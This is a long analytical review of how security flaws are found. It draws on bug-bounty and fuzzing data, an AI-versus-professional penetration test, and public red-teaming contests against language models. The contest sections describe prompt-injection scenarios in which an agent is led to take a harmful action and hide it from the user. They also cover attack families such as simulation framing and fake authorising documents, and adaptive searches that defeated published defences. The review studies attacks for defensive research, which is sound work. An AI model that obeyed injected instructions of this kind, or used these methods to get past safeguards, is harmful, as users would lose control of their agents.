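Chromium's stable releases had more than six times as many bug hunters as its pre-release versions, and those hunters had more than six times as long to find each flaw before it was fixed. Yet the rediscovery rate was only twice as high. Atefi and colleagues conclude that flaws in stable releases are harder to find because testers have already removed many of the easy ones. The timing of reports supports this. The chance of rediscovery was highest in the first few days, then fell and stayed low for a long time, as we would expect if a few flaws were easy to find and many were hard.

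Votipka and colleagues interviewed hackers and testers about their experience, while Atefi and colleagues compared the flaws that outside hunters and internal teams reported. In Chromium, internal teams most often reported code that reads or writes outside its allotted memory, while outside hunters most often reported code that uses memory after releasing it. In Firefox, both groups most often reported the first kind of error, but outside hunters found most flaws in the code that represents web pages, and internal teams found most in the part that compiles JavaScript, the language that makes pages interactive. The two groups' reports also differed in severity and programming language.

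We would expect these differences if each group knew about different kinds of flaw. However, Google's automated system files many of the internal Chromium reports, so part of the contrast may be between people and machines. The groups also looked in different places, with 79% of outside Chromium reports concerning stable releases, compared with 50% of internal ones. With so many reports, even a modest difference in habits would be statistically significant.

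Real attackers may differ from both groups. Atefi and colleagues identified 37 Chromium flaws and 18 Firefox flaws that attackers had exploited. In Firefox, the component attackers exploited most often was one where outside hunters rarely reported flaws. These numbers are too small to show much about attackers in general, but they are a reason not to assume that more hunters of the same kind would find the flaws an attacker would.

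### Estimating how many flaws remain

Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by catching some, marking them, putting them back and catching a second batch. If few fish in the second batch have marks, the lake probably holds many more. The same method, called *capture–recapture*, gives an estimate of the number of flaws in a program:

*N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m*

Here *N* is the estimated total number of flaws, *n₁* and *n₂* are how many each of two searchers found, and *m* is how many both found.

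Suppose one searcher finds 40 flaws and a second finds 30, including six that the first also found. The second searcher has then found 15% of the first searcher's flaws. If the second searcher also found 15% of all the flaws, the total would be 30 / 0.15 = 200. Together the two found 40 + 30 − 6 = 64, which would leave 136 unfound.

The calculation assumes that every flaw is equally easy to find and that the searchers work independently. Neither is likely to be true. In the table, three very different invented programs produce the same three numbers: 40, 30 and six.

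| Flaws in the program | First searcher finds | Second searcher finds | Expected number in common | Flaws left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200, all equally hard | 40 | 30 | 6 | 136 |
| 30 easy and 500 hard | 15 easy, 25 hard | 10 easy, 20 hard | 5 easy, 1 hard | 466 |
| 50 memory errors and 50 permission errors | 35 memory, 5 permission | 5 memory, 25 permission | 3.5 memory, 2.5 permission | 36 |

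In the second program, both searchers tend to find the easy flaws. This raises the overlap, so the formula's estimate is less than half the true total. In the third, each searcher specialises, which lowers the overlap and makes the estimate twice the true total. An overlap of six could therefore mean that the searchers know different things, or that they are similar and the program has very many flaws.

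Sorting the flaws by type can help distinguish these possibilities. In the third program, the first searcher found mostly memory errors and the second found mostly permission errors. Adding a third searcher with the same training as the first would also help. If the two specialists in memory errors found mostly the same flaws, the low overlap between the original pair would reflect different knowledge.

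Using this method on a language model would also require a rule for when two jailbreaks count as the same flaw. If two red-teamers each find 20 jailbreaks, they might have none in common word for word, eight in common by technique, and all of them in common if "fiction" counts as a single flaw. The estimated number of remaining jailbreaks would depend on which rule is used.

### Falling returns for bounty hunters

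Overlap compares one searcher with another. A different kind of evidence comes from following the same searchers as they keep looking. Maillart, Zhao and colleagues (2016), in *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?*, studied 35 public bounties on HackerOne, a website that runs them for many companies. They began with a simple model in which each discovery makes the next one less likely:

*Pₖ₊₁ = β × Pₖ*

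*Pₖ* is the chance of making one more discovery after *k* discoveries, and β is a constant below 1. If β were 0.5, each discovery would halve the chance of another.

In the data, the chance that a hunter made a *k*th find in the same bounty fell roughly in proportion to 1/*k*¹·⁸⁵. On that curve, a tenth find is about 70 times rarer than a first. The hunter's total reward grew roughly in proportion to *k*¹·⁴⁰, which was too slow to make up for this. Maillart and colleagues multiplied the two to get a measure of the expected payoff:

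*expected payoff ∝ k⁻¹·⁸⁵ × k¹·⁴⁰ = k⁻⁰·⁴⁵*

By the tenth find, the payoff is down to about 35% of its starting value. Hunters who moved between bounties did better. Across all bounties, the chance of a *k*th find fell only in proportion to 1/*k*¹·⁰⁵, and the expected payoff rose slowly, in proportion to *k*⁰·¹⁹.

One explanation is that each hunter has particular skills and habits, finds the flaws they are suited to finding, and then gets stuck. A newcomer with different habits can still find flaws in the same software. Maillart and colleagues found that the number of flaws reported in a bounty grew in proportion to *h*¹·¹⁰, where *h* is the number of hunters, so twice as many hunters reported about 2.1 times as many flaws. They recommend that companies focus on recruiting new hunters rather than keeping those who have already done well.

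The link between the number of hunters and the number of flaws found doesn't prove that the extra hunters caused the extra finds. Software with many flaws, or a company that pays well, would also attract more hunters. A hunter's finds also fall partly because hunters choose to leave for easier targets. In the simplest version of the analysis, each new bounty program launched in a month was associated with about 1.2 fewer reports to each existing one. Maillart and colleagues had no data on how long anyone spent searching.

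These results fit the attack-knowledge view fairly well, since it predicts that returns will fall steeply once a person has tried every technique they know. But the same hunters later succeeded against other companies' software, which looks like general skill. However, a hunter who knows one common type of website flaw could do the same by trying it on every new website. Distinguishing the two explanations requires knowing whether the hunters' later finds were of the same type as their earlier ones.

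### The exponential cost of running the same search

Automated searches also have falling returns, which researchers can measure more precisely because human testers may get bored or leave for better-paid jobs. Fuzzing tests software by feeding it huge numbers of automatically generated inputs to see whether any make it crash or misbehave. Böhme and Falk (2020), in *Fuzzing*, ran two popular fuzzers on almost 300 programs, using more than four years of processor time.

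Böhme and Falk found that each additional flaw within a fixed time required exponentially more machines. Finding the same flaws faster required a much smaller increase. On one set of 25 programs, they estimated that 512 machines would find in under a minute what a single machine found in 5 hours and 40 minutes. They rescaled this estimate from the single machine's timings, assuming that machines can share their work without overhead, so finding new flaws would take even more machines in practice.

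Their explanation uses the formula for repeated attempts, applied to each flaw and added up:

*S(n) = sum over all flaws of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ]*

*S(n)* is the expected number of different flaws found after *n* inputs, and *pᵢ* is the chance that a single input reveals flaw *i*. With 2ˣ times as many machines, the expected number is *S*(2ˣ*n*).

Suppose a hypothetical program has five flaws. One input in a thousand reveals the first, one in ten thousand the second, and so on up to one in ten million for the fifth. A fuzzer finds an average of 1.7 flaws after 10,000 inputs, 2.7 after 100,000, and 3.7 after a million. Each additional flaw takes ten times as many inputs to find as the one before, but a new search would find the first flaw again after only about a thousand inputs.

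This is good news for defenders. Böhme and Falk imagine that Google runs its fuzzers for a month on 2.5 million machines, a hundred times as many as usual, and fixes the five critical flaws it finds. They estimate that an attacker who then ran the same fuzzers for a month on twice as many machines would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another critical flaw.

The result depends on using "the same fuzzers". Microsoft's *Equation of a Fuzzing Curve* describes a familiar experience in which a company runs a sophisticated fuzzer millions of times until it seems to have found every flaw, and then someone finds many more with a new fuzzer written in five lines of code. The new fuzzer generates different inputs, so a flaw that had a one-in-a-billion chance of being found with the old one may now have a one-in-a-thousand chance.

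A plateau can be misleading even without a new method. Böhme and Falk ran a fuzzer for three months on libxml2, a library for reading structured text. The amount of code it reached grew slowly and steadily, jumped suddenly, then grew steadily again. Anyone who had stopped the test before the jump would have underestimated how much was left to explore.

### Ten professionals and an AI agent on one network

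Bounty records don't show who looked at what, or for how long. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025), Lin, Jones and colleagues gave ten professionals and several AI agents the same target, a university network of about 8,000 computers and other devices. Each professional received $2,000 and spent up to ten hours on it.

The ten professionals submitted 69 valid reports covering 49 different flaws, and each person found between three and 13 flaws. Eight found a way to control certain Windows machines remotely, and six found a flaw in a device for managing servers. The other 55 reports cover 47 flaws, most of them found by only one or two people each.

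The two highest-scoring professionals reported 13 and 8 valid flaws, with only one in common, judging by the titles. Capture–recapture gives an estimate of 13 × 8 ÷ 1 = 104 flaws in total. It is hard to draw conclusions from such a low overlap, because one more shared flaw would have halved the estimate to 52.

Low overlap in this study is at least partly due to the size of the network. With 8,000 devices and ten hours, people had to choose where to look, and two equally knowledgeable testers could easily have chosen different places. The time people spent actively working did not correlate with their success. This is evidence against persistence as the main reason some did better, although ten people are too few to rule it out. The winner had also studied the network from outside before the test formally began, and Lin and colleagues think this familiarity sped up the work.

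The best AI agent came second. It used ARTEMIS, a system in which one AI model gives tasks to others and checks their findings. Lin and colleagues scored each flaw by its severity and by how technically difficult it was to find and exploit.

| Participant | Valid flaws | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Best professional | 13 | 111.4 |
| ARTEMIS with models from three companies | 9 | 95.2 |
| Second-best professional | 8 | 90.0 |
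| ARTEMIS with GPT-5 | 6 | 53.2 |
| OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5 | 4 | 38.6 |
| Lowest-scoring professional | 3 | 25.4 |
| CyAgent with GPT-5 | 4 | 19.4 |

The ranking depends on the scoring system. Another professional also found 13 valid flaws but scored only 85.8, so ARTEMIS would have come third on a count of valid flaws. These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably do better.

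People and agents missed different flaws, often because of their tools. ARTEMIS couldn't easily operate graphical interfaces, so it missed the Windows flaw that eight professionals found. But working through text commands helped it with an older server-management device. The professionals gave up on that device because their browsers wouldn't load its outdated page, while both versions of ARTEMIS got in. Six of the professionals had broken into the newer device, which had the same flaw, so they had the necessary attack knowledge but couldn't apply it to the older one.

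People and agents also followed up leads differently. One professional noticed a promising directory server, planned to return to it and never did. ARTEMIS could send another agent to investigate such a lead immediately, and had up to eight working at once. But it tended to report a flaw and move on, while the best professionals used one flaw to look for others.

Lin and colleagues then gave ARTEMIS hints of varying detail about where to look for four flaws it had missed. It found each at least once. They conclude that its main difficulty was recognising patterns that suggest a flaw, rather than carrying out the attack. That conclusion resembles the attack-knowledge view, in which experts succeed because they recognise more. But a hint also narrows the search, so ARTEMIS might have found the same flaws with more time and no new knowledge.

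The three GPT-5 agents in the table are better evidence that knowledge isn't the whole explanation. They used the same model, so they presumably had much the same knowledge of security, but ARTEMIS scored almost three times as high as CyAgent. The two scored almost the same on a standard set of security puzzles, at 48.6% and 45.9%. ARTEMIS seems to have gained from planning, taking notes and dividing up the work, which could help on many kinds of target. It also ran for the full ten hours, while Codex stopped in under 20 minutes and CyAgent in under two hours, so some of the difference comes from the number of attempts.

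### Exhausted flaws or exhausted methods?

When reports of new flaws slow down, either the software has few flaws left and is fairly safe, or the searchers' methods can't find the rest. In the second case, the software is safe only until someone thinks of a new method.

Easy flaws do run out, as the browser data suggest. But the duplicate reports in Chromium suggest that hunters there weren't close to running out of flaws. If they had been competing for fewer and fewer, they should have reported the same ones more and more often. Atefi and colleagues found about 18 duplicates for every 100 original reports, and describe the figure as fairly stable from year to year between 2008 and 2022. Programmers kept adding new code, and with it new flaws, so this doesn't show that the old code still had many.

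The surge in discoveries in 2026 is a much larger test. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. According to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws* (2026), Microsoft fixed more flaws in October than in any earlier full year, and it also attributes the volume to language models.

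Software clearly had far more flaws than people were finding before. If AI models had only run the old searches on more machines, Böhme and Falk's result suggests that doubling the number of flaws found in well-tested programs would have taken an enormous number of machines. It is therefore more likely that earlier searches of such programs slowed because their methods were exhausted, not because few flaws remained. Unlike a fuzzer, a language model can read code and form an idea of what might be wrong with it.

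Other causes could also have contributed to the surge. Much of the world's software had never been searched carefully, so even an old method can find many flaws in it with little effort. AI models now write a lot of code, which may contain new flaws. Developers may also be recording minor problems that they would once have fixed quietly. The share of recorded flaws that attackers exploit has stayed near 1.4%, so the surge doesn't consist only of trivial finds, but that share is little evidence of how hard the flaws were to find.

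Dating the flaws would help separate these causes. If AI models find many flaws in code that skilled people and fuzzers had searched for years without success, the old methods had stopped finding flaws that were still there. If most of the flaws are in new or neglected code, the surge is weaker evidence about methods. Comparing the flaws that different AI models find would also help. Models that keep reporting the same flaws in old code probably share a method, and another method might reveal more.

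Duplicate rates from 2026 will need careful interpretation because developers are struggling to keep up with fixes. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) cites a count of 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's public ledger and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. When a flaw goes unfixed for months, other people have more time to find it again, so duplicates could rise even while a very large number of flaws remain undiscovered.

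## What public red-teaming contests show

In public red-teaming contests, hundreds of people attack the same AI models and the organisers can count failed attempts, which bug databases barely record. But entrants usually choose which models to attack and how long to spend, so the person with the most successes isn't necessarily the most skilled.

### Separating effectiveness from volume

One of the first large exercises used paid workers instead of contestants. *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022) describes how 324 crowdworkers tried to make Anthropic's AI assistants say harmful things. The workers made 38,961 attacks, each a short conversation. About 50 people made roughly 80% of them.

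The pay may partly explain this imbalance. Most workers earned $7.50 to $9.50 for every five conversations, so fast workers earned more. Some reused a template that asked for insults, changing only a few words each time. Someone who did this hundreds of times could collect many successes without being good at red-teaming.

To separate effectiveness from volume, Ganguli and colleagues used a *mixed model*, a statistical method that estimates the effects of the target and of each person at the same time. A separate AI model scored how harmful the worst reply in each conversation was. In simplified form:

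*harmfulness of worst reply = usual score for that target + effect of that person + adjustments + chance*

A person's effect is how much more harmful the replies they elicit tend to be than the replies other people elicit from the same target. The researchers adjusted for how harmful the person's stated plan was and which website they were hired through. They also assigned workers at random to 12 targets without telling them which one they had, so nobody could improve their score by choosing an easy target.

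A mixed model also moves each person's average towards the overall average, and moves it further for people who made fewer attacks. Suppose it multiplies each person's observed advantage by *n* ÷ (*n* + 10), where *n* is their number of attacks and the 10 is invented. A worker whose two attacks averaged 3 points above the overall average gets an estimate of 3 × 2/12 = 0.5. A worker whose 90 attacks averaged 1 point above it gets 1 × 90/100 = 0.9. More attacks make an estimate more certain, but a worker whose 1,000 attacks match the overall average still gets an estimate of 0.

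Some workers were much more effective than others on this measure, so they differed in more than their number of attempts. But a worker's estimated effect doesn't separate skill from attack knowledge or subject expertise. The statistical model also gave each worker a single effect for all targets, so it couldn't show whether the workers who did best against one kind of AI model also did best against the others. Estimating a separate effect for each worker on each kind of AI model would show this, and the random assignment would make the comparison fair.

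The workers also missed role-play attacks, which are now very familiar. Anthropic's staff found that role-play worked against the models trained most heavily to be harmless, but Ganguli and colleagues say it was absent from the workers' data, which included almost 8,000 attacks on those models. An attacker who knew about role-play at the time would have had an advantage that the workers had not found in thousands of attempts.

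### Contests that are too easy or too hard

Contests with prizes soon became much larger. HackAPrompt, held in 2023, had more than 2,800 entrants, who submitted over 200 prompts each on average. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on a contest in which almost 2,000 entrants made 1.8 million attempts to break AI agents, or about 900 each. They attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios and succeeded more than 62,000 times.

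The company Gray Swan ran the agent contest on its website, Arena. On the published leaderboard, the top ten entrants had 8,955 different successes between them (Gray Swan, 2025). They were about 0.5% of the entrants and had at least 14% of the successes.

Five people tied at the top of the leaderboard with a score of 924, so the scores can't be used to rank the very best. 924 looks like a ceiling because it equals 44 scenarios multiplied by 21 models, so these five may have succeeded at nearly everything there was to try. Gray Swan broke the tie by speed, which could reflect skill or just being free when new scenarios appeared.

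A contest can also be too hard to reveal differences in skill. Willison (2026) reports on a challenge in which about 2,000 people sent emails to an AI assistant to try to make it leak a secret. The assistant ran on Claude Opus 4.6 with a short list of rules against prompt injection. All of the roughly 6,000 attempts failed, so every participant got the same score. Participants averaged three attempts each, so most also had little chance to learn from their failures.

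### A contest with 13 models and 41 scenarios

The contest that Dziemian and colleagues analysed in March 2026 avoided both extremes. Its 464 entrants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models over three weeks, and 8,648 of them succeeded, or 3.2%. (OpenAI has since tried its automated red-teamer, GPT-Red, on scenarios from this contest.)

All the attacks were prompt injections hidden in material that an AI agent read. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must get the assistant to mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit it from the summary. In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent took the harmful action and its final answer gave the user no sign of it.

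The agent used tools such as email or shopping services in 18 scenarios, wrote code in 15, and operated a computer through its screen in eight. The success rates cover 37 scenarios because the organisers left out four that came from a trial round.

Entrants could read the whole conversation before they attacked, and they knew which action the agent had to take. Real attackers often have to find these things out, so the contest didn't test that skill. It also made knowledge of particular models harder to use, because each entrant saw the models under a different set of made-up names. A tip about a named model's weakness would not have told an entrant which one to attack.

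### Most successes came from the people who tried most

The top 50 entrants accounted for about 88% of attempts and about 88% of successes. Dziemian and colleagues take this as a sign that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results. But if the same 50 people led on both measures, they succeeded about as often per attempt as everyone else.

| | Top 50 | Other 414 |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per person | about 4,800 | about 80 |
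| Successes per person | about 150 | about 2.5 |
| Success rate per attempt | 3.2% | 3.2% |

The two groups of 50 may not be the same people. If the 50 people with the most successes had made only 80% of the attempts, for example, their success rate would have been 3.5%, compared with 1.9% for everyone else. That would be a real advantage, but much smaller than the sixtyfold difference in successes per person.

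Equal success rates would not prove equal ability either, because some targets were far harder than others. Attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.5. An attacker with twice the average success rate against Opus would therefore succeed 1% of the time, while one with half the average rate against Gemini would succeed more than 4% of the time. Most models attracted between 130 and 160 attackers, so entrants as a group spread their attention fairly evenly, but these totals don't show which models the top 50 preferred.

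Skill may also affect how many attempts people make, since someone who succeeds on the first evening has a reason to come back and someone who fails 80 times may give up. If so, adjusting for the number of attempts would hide some of the difference between good and bad attackers.

Contests between people may partly measure how well they use AI models to write attacks. In an interview published by Gray Swan, a red-teamer describes a 4,225-word jailbreak that Claude wrote on request.

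### Why the success rate stayed level

Dziemian and colleagues plotted the cumulative number of successful attacks on each model against the number of attempts. The lines were close to straight, so later attempts succeeded about as often as earlier ones. In software bounties, by contrast, a hunter's tenth find in a program is much rarer than the first.

The main reason is probably how the contest counted successes. A bounty usually pays for a flaw only once, but the contest counted repeated successes against the same model in the same scenario, as long as the text of each attack was not identical to an earlier one. An entrant who found an attack that worked could change a few words and add to the total.

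Attackers succeeded repeatedly against Claude Opus 4.5, but in only 13 of 37 scenarios. They made about 12,000 attempts, an average of 324 per scenario. If every attempt had had the same 0.5% chance of success, we would expect them to have succeeded at least once in about 30 scenarios. Some scenarios must have been much harder than others, or attracted far fewer attempts.

Successes against several models, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, began to rise faster somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that people had discovered effective strategies and were reusing them. The average success rate may therefore have stayed level because attackers were learning what worked while the easy opportunities ran out. The organisers also introduced new scenarios partway through, which created fresh opportunities.

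We would expect a flat success rate if the number of attempts explained most success. But these lines combine hundreds of people, some of whom may have improved while others got stuck. Following each person's attempts at a single scenario would show whether returns fell for individuals, as they do for bounty hunters.

### Five groups of nearly identical attacks

Dziemian and colleagues also looked for attacks that worked in many scenarios with hardly any changes. They used a language model to represent the meaning of each successful attack in a sample as a list of numbers, then linked attacks whose lists were very similar. Five groups of linked attacks covered at least three scenarios each.

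| Idea behind the attacks | Attacks | Scenarios | Models | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A pretend simulation | 63 | 21 | 9 | 1 |
| A formal document replacing the rules | 11 | 8 | 5 | 1 |
| Rules that stand out through formatting | 18 | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| Invented ethical settings | 6 | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Harmless text before the instructions | 19 | 3 | 9 | 9 |

Four of the groups each came from a single person. This could support the general-skill view, since each of the four wrote an attack that worked widely and that nobody else in the sample had matched. The simulation attack that worked in 21 scenarios used a familiar idea. Entrants presented the task as a simulation, game or piece of fiction in 9,263 attempts, of which 3.7% succeeded, only slightly more than average. Knowing about this type of attack was evidently not enough to produce the version that worked so widely.

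The same result also shows how attack knowledge can be mistaken for general skill. The person behind the simulation attacks succeeded in 21 scenarios and against nine models by making small changes to one template. On a leaderboard, that record looks like the work of someone who can adapt to almost anything, but the person might have had to start again if the template had stopped working.

The method makes single-author groups more likely. People tend to repeat their own wording, so someone else who worded the same idea differently could be left out of the group. The sample also included at most nine successful attacks per combination of model and scenario, which could have excluded other people's versions. The nine people in the last group might have found the same attack independently, but Dziemian and colleagues warn that entrants may have produced similar templates because they already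 knew the same techniques.

These templates explain only a small part of the contest's results. The five groups contain 117 of the 2,679 sampled attacks, about 4%. Most of the other attacks either worked in only one or two scenarios or needed more rewriting to work elsewhere.

### Attacks that transfer between models

Dziemian and colleagues then reran the sampled attacks on all 13 models and two others, keeping each attack in its original scenario. The table shows how often attacks that had broken one model worked on Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, and on the other models.

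| Attacks that had broken | Success on Claude Opus 4.5 | Success on other models |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | at least 50% | 44–81% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | over 10% | up to 69% |
| GPT-5, GPT-5.1 or Grok 4 | 1–5% | over 10% on each |
| Qwen3 VL 235B | 0% | 1% on Claude Sonnet 4.5, 25–64% on weaker models |

Dziemian and colleagues suggest that attacks on robust models exploit more fundamental weaknesses in how models follow instructions. A simpler explanation is that an attack that breaks a hard target will usually break an easier one. Suppose the log-odds of success equal an attack's strength minus the target's difficulty. An attack with strength 5 has a 50% chance against a model with difficulty 5 and a 98% chance against one with difficulty 1. An attack with strength 1 has a 50% chance against the easier model but a 2% chance against the harder one. This produces the same lopsided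 pattern of transfer even if both models have the same kind of weakness.

Part of the pattern may come from differences in how hard the scenarios were. Attackers broke Opus in only about a third of them, and these were probably among the easiest, which would have given the 44 sampled attacks on Opus an advantage when the researchers tried them on other models. Attacks on Qwen came from a wider range of scenarios, including many in which nobody had broken Opus. Comparing attacks from the same scenarios would show how much of the pattern remains.

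The 2025 contest on AI agents had a similar result. According to *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, attacks that worked on more robust models transferred better to other models, and models from the same developer tended to have the same weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on Gemini 1.5 Flash and 33% on Llama 3.3 70B.

Entrants could reuse attacks that had worked on one model against other models, so success on many models is weak evidence of general skill unless the entrant needed different attacks for them.

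Transfer also has limits. About 45% of the attacks in the sample worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, but only 16% worked on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, which was not in the contest. The researchers usually tried each attack only once per model, so small differences in these rates mean little.

### Different settings favoured different strategies

Changing the type of task seems to matter more than changing the model. Dziemian and colleagues sorted the attempts into 27 strategies and listed the three most successful for tool use, coding and computer use. Only one strategy appeared on more than one list. Three lists of three strategies drawn at random from the 27 would also share about one, so knowing the best strategies in one setting was little help in predicting the best in another.

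Strategies carried over better between models. Writing text that imitates a model's own reasoning was among the top three strategies against OpenAI's models, Anthropic's models and the open-weight models, whose files anyone can download. This is consistent with near transfer.

An attacker who knew the best strategies for tool use would therefore have had more to learn when moving to coding than when moving to another developer's model. This supports the attack-knowledge view, although someone with general skill might learn the new strategies faster. Researchers could test this with the contest data by comparing how quickly people first succeeded after changing settings.

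Across the whole contest, however, the choice of strategy made little difference. The average success rate was between 3.0% and 4.3% for 24 of the 27 strategies, and between 1.6% and 1.9% for the other three. If knowing the names of good strategies were enough, we might expect larger gaps. How well someone carried out a strategy, or matched it to the scenario, probably mattered more. The averages may hide some differences, though, because most attempts combined several strategies, and a strategy that worked well in coding could have failed elsewhere.

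Another contest suggests that some attacks do carry over between tasks. Lambda's *Prompt injection doesn't care what your agent does for a living* examines 1,433 winning attacks from a contest the company ran with a group at the University of California, Berkeley. Many were not specific to one kind of business. For example, a false claim of approval from a senior manager could fool an expense agent, and much the same trick could make a supply agent order far too much stock.

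The two findings may be compatible. An agent that handles expenses and one that orders stock deal with different subjects, but both have to decide whether somebody has authorised a payment or purchase. An agent that writes code or clicks buttons on a screen does a different kind of work and reads different material. Attack knowledge may therefore be useful across many subjects, but how useful it is may still depend on how the agent operates.

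### Do the same people keep winning?

The most direct evidence of lasting skill would be the same people leading on new scenarios and new models. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the open-weight model company Reflection, lists further rounds of the injection contest where this could be checked, in the first quarter of 2026 and in April, June, July and August. But its results compare models and don't identify the best entrants.

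Prize money roughly indicates who keeps winning. An undated table on Gray Swan's *Single Turn Harmful Outputs* page lists 15 top winners, apparently across all the company's contests. Eight of them also finished in the top ten of the 2025 agent contest. One of the eight has a total only $12 higher than their prizes from the agent contest, so the table almost certainly includes those prizes. Subtracting them shows how much each of the eight won in other contests.

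| Entrant | Agent contest | All contests | Won elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wyatt Walls | $5,914 | $10,870 | $4,956 |
| diogenesofsinope | $2,932 | $7,112 | $4,180 |
| Bob1 | $6,740 | $9,516 | $2,776 |
| Scrattlebeard | $5,205 | $7,253 | $2,048 |
| Strigiformes | $3,659 | $4,667 | $1,008 |
| zardav | $7,332 | $7,997 | $665 |
| Clovis Mint | $9,262 | $9,483 | $221 |
| P1njec70r | $6,436 | $6,448 | $12 |

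Four of the eight had won more than $2,000 in other contests, so their success in the agent contest was not a fluke. Three had won less than $700 elsewhere, including zardav, who came first in the agent contest. They may have done badly in the other contests or not entered them. People who have time to enter often can also win more prize money, and the table doesn't show how many attempts anyone made.

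Weak evidence suggests that one Gray Swan contestant also succeeded on another platform. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025), a paper on Microsoft's contest for prompt injection by email, lists an author with the same name as Haris Umair, who is ninth in Gray Swan's table. The author list includes people from outside the organising institutions and marks some with a trophy, so they were probably successful entrants. If this is the same person, they did well against targets built by two organisations, though both contests involved prompt injection.

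Full records from several rounds would allow a much better test. Researchers could compare each person's first 20 attempts at every new scenario, which would remove most of the advantage of having more time. If the people who did best in April also did best in August, their advantage would have lasted through a change of scenarios and models. Researchers could then exclude attacks that closely resembled each person's earlier successes. If the advantage disappeared, it would seem to have come from reusing old attacks, but if it remained, it would be good evidence of general skill.

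New entrants would make this comparison more informative. On its *Latest News* page, Gray Swan announced a $300,000 challenge in October 2026 to find "the Next Generation of AI Red Teamers". Newcomers and previous winners could attack the same unfamiliar targets with the same number of attempts. If the newcomers caught up after reading the winners' past attacks, the winners' advantage would have been mostly knowledge that others could learn.

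## Stored attacks compared with attacks adapted to the target

Newcomers could learn from past winners' attacks only while those attacks still worked, and developers read them too. A developer can train a model to refuse known attacks or add a classifier that recognises them. The attacker can then revise the attack based on how the target behaves, which is called an *adaptive attack*.

### Twelve defences that had stopped known attacks

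*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences against jailbreaks and prompt injections. Most of the papers introducing these defences had reported attack success rates near zero. Researchers often get such figures by replaying previously published attacks or running a general-purpose attack program without adapting it to the defence.

Three of the defences changed the instructions around a request, for example by marking which text the model should trust. Three trained the model on examples of attacks. Four added a separate detector, and two ran a check that the attacker was not supposed to know about.

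Nasr and colleagues used a search program against eight of the defences. The AI model Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote new versions of an attack, the program tried them on the target, and another model scored the results from 1 to 10. The program then gave Gemini a selection of past attempts, with the target's responses, to improve on. It sent up to 800 queries per test case. For the other four defences, they trained an attacking model by rewarding it for getting closer to success.

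The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. The table gives some results from the prompt injection tests, where the fixed attack was a standard template that came with the test set.

| Target | Fixed attack | Adaptive search | Median queries to first success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no added defence | 30% | 100% | 13 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with trusted text marked | 28% | 99% | 14 |
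| Gemini 2.5 Pro with the detector PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 |
| GPT-5 Mini, no added defence | 0% | 75% | 58 |
| MetaSecAlign, a model trained to resist injections | 5% | 96% | 37 |

PIGuard stopped the fixed attack every time, but the search got past it in 71% of cases. PIGuard also cut the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed from 74% to 39%. The fixed attack never worked on GPT-5 Mini, even without an added defence, so a stored attack can stop working just because the target model is different.

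The table exaggerates the benefit of adapting because it compares a single template with a search that made hundreds of attempts. Some of the gain must come from the number of attempts. A fairer comparison would give the attacker 800 different stored attacks and no chance to revise them.

Nasr and colleagues also tested how much knowing the defence helped the search. They guarded the open model Llama 3.3 70B with MELON, one of the two defences with a hidden check. The search succeeded 76% of the time without any information about MELON and 95% of the time when they gave it information on how MELON worked.

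### People against the search program

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with $20,000 in prizes and more than 500 entrants. The entrants and the search program had 29 scenarios in common, each pairing a task and a defence with a particular model. The entrants collectively broke all 29, while the search broke 69%. Only three people tried every scenario. The best of them broke 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

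The 100% figure is weak evidence of how skilled any one person was. If 500 people each had a 1% chance of breaking a scenario, there would be a 99% chance that at least one would succeed. The search ran only once on each scenario, and Nasr and colleagues think several independent runs would have improved its result considerably.

The program and the best individual are closer, and the difference between them rests on roughly two scenarios out of 29. People also put more effort into some scenarios than others, whereas the program followed the same routine each time. Nasr and colleagues say the result would be more reliable if everyone had made the same number of attempts at each scenario. They also warn against comparing the program with the average entrant, since many entrants were beginners or sent the same thing over and over.

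People seemed to learn more from each attempt than the search did, since collectively they needed fewer queries to break the same share of the scenarios. But a person may spend several minutes on a query that a program writes in seconds, so people might lose this advantage if the comparison measured hours instead of queries.

The contest also suggests that some defences hardly hindered attackers. For five defences, entrants attacked the same task on six models with and without the defence, not knowing which version they had. In 17 of these 30 comparisons, a larger share of attempts succeeded *with* the defence. The defences probably didn't make the models weaker. Entrants may have worked out an attack on one version and reused it on the other. MELON was the exception, as success rates were lower with it on five of the six models.

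### Old ideas in new wording

The search program tried disguises, unusual formats, other languages and various encodings. Nasr and colleagues looked through its attacks and, "at a glance", noticed no completely new strategy. They similarly say of their methods that existing attack ideas are enough to expose weaknesses if the attacker adapts them carefully.

If that impression is right, the search succeeded by adjusting known ideas rather than inventing new ones. Defences that stopped particular wordings failed against other wordings of the same idea. An attack family can therefore stay useful long after its best-known examples stop working. This agrees with what red-teamers told Inie and colleagues, that strategies outlast techniques.

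This supports the attack-knowledge view in that attackers could start from known ideas and didn't need to invent anything. But it also counts against that view, because the ideas were public and the people and programs with access to them still got very different results. Those differences came from how well they adapted the ideas to the target, or how many times they tried.

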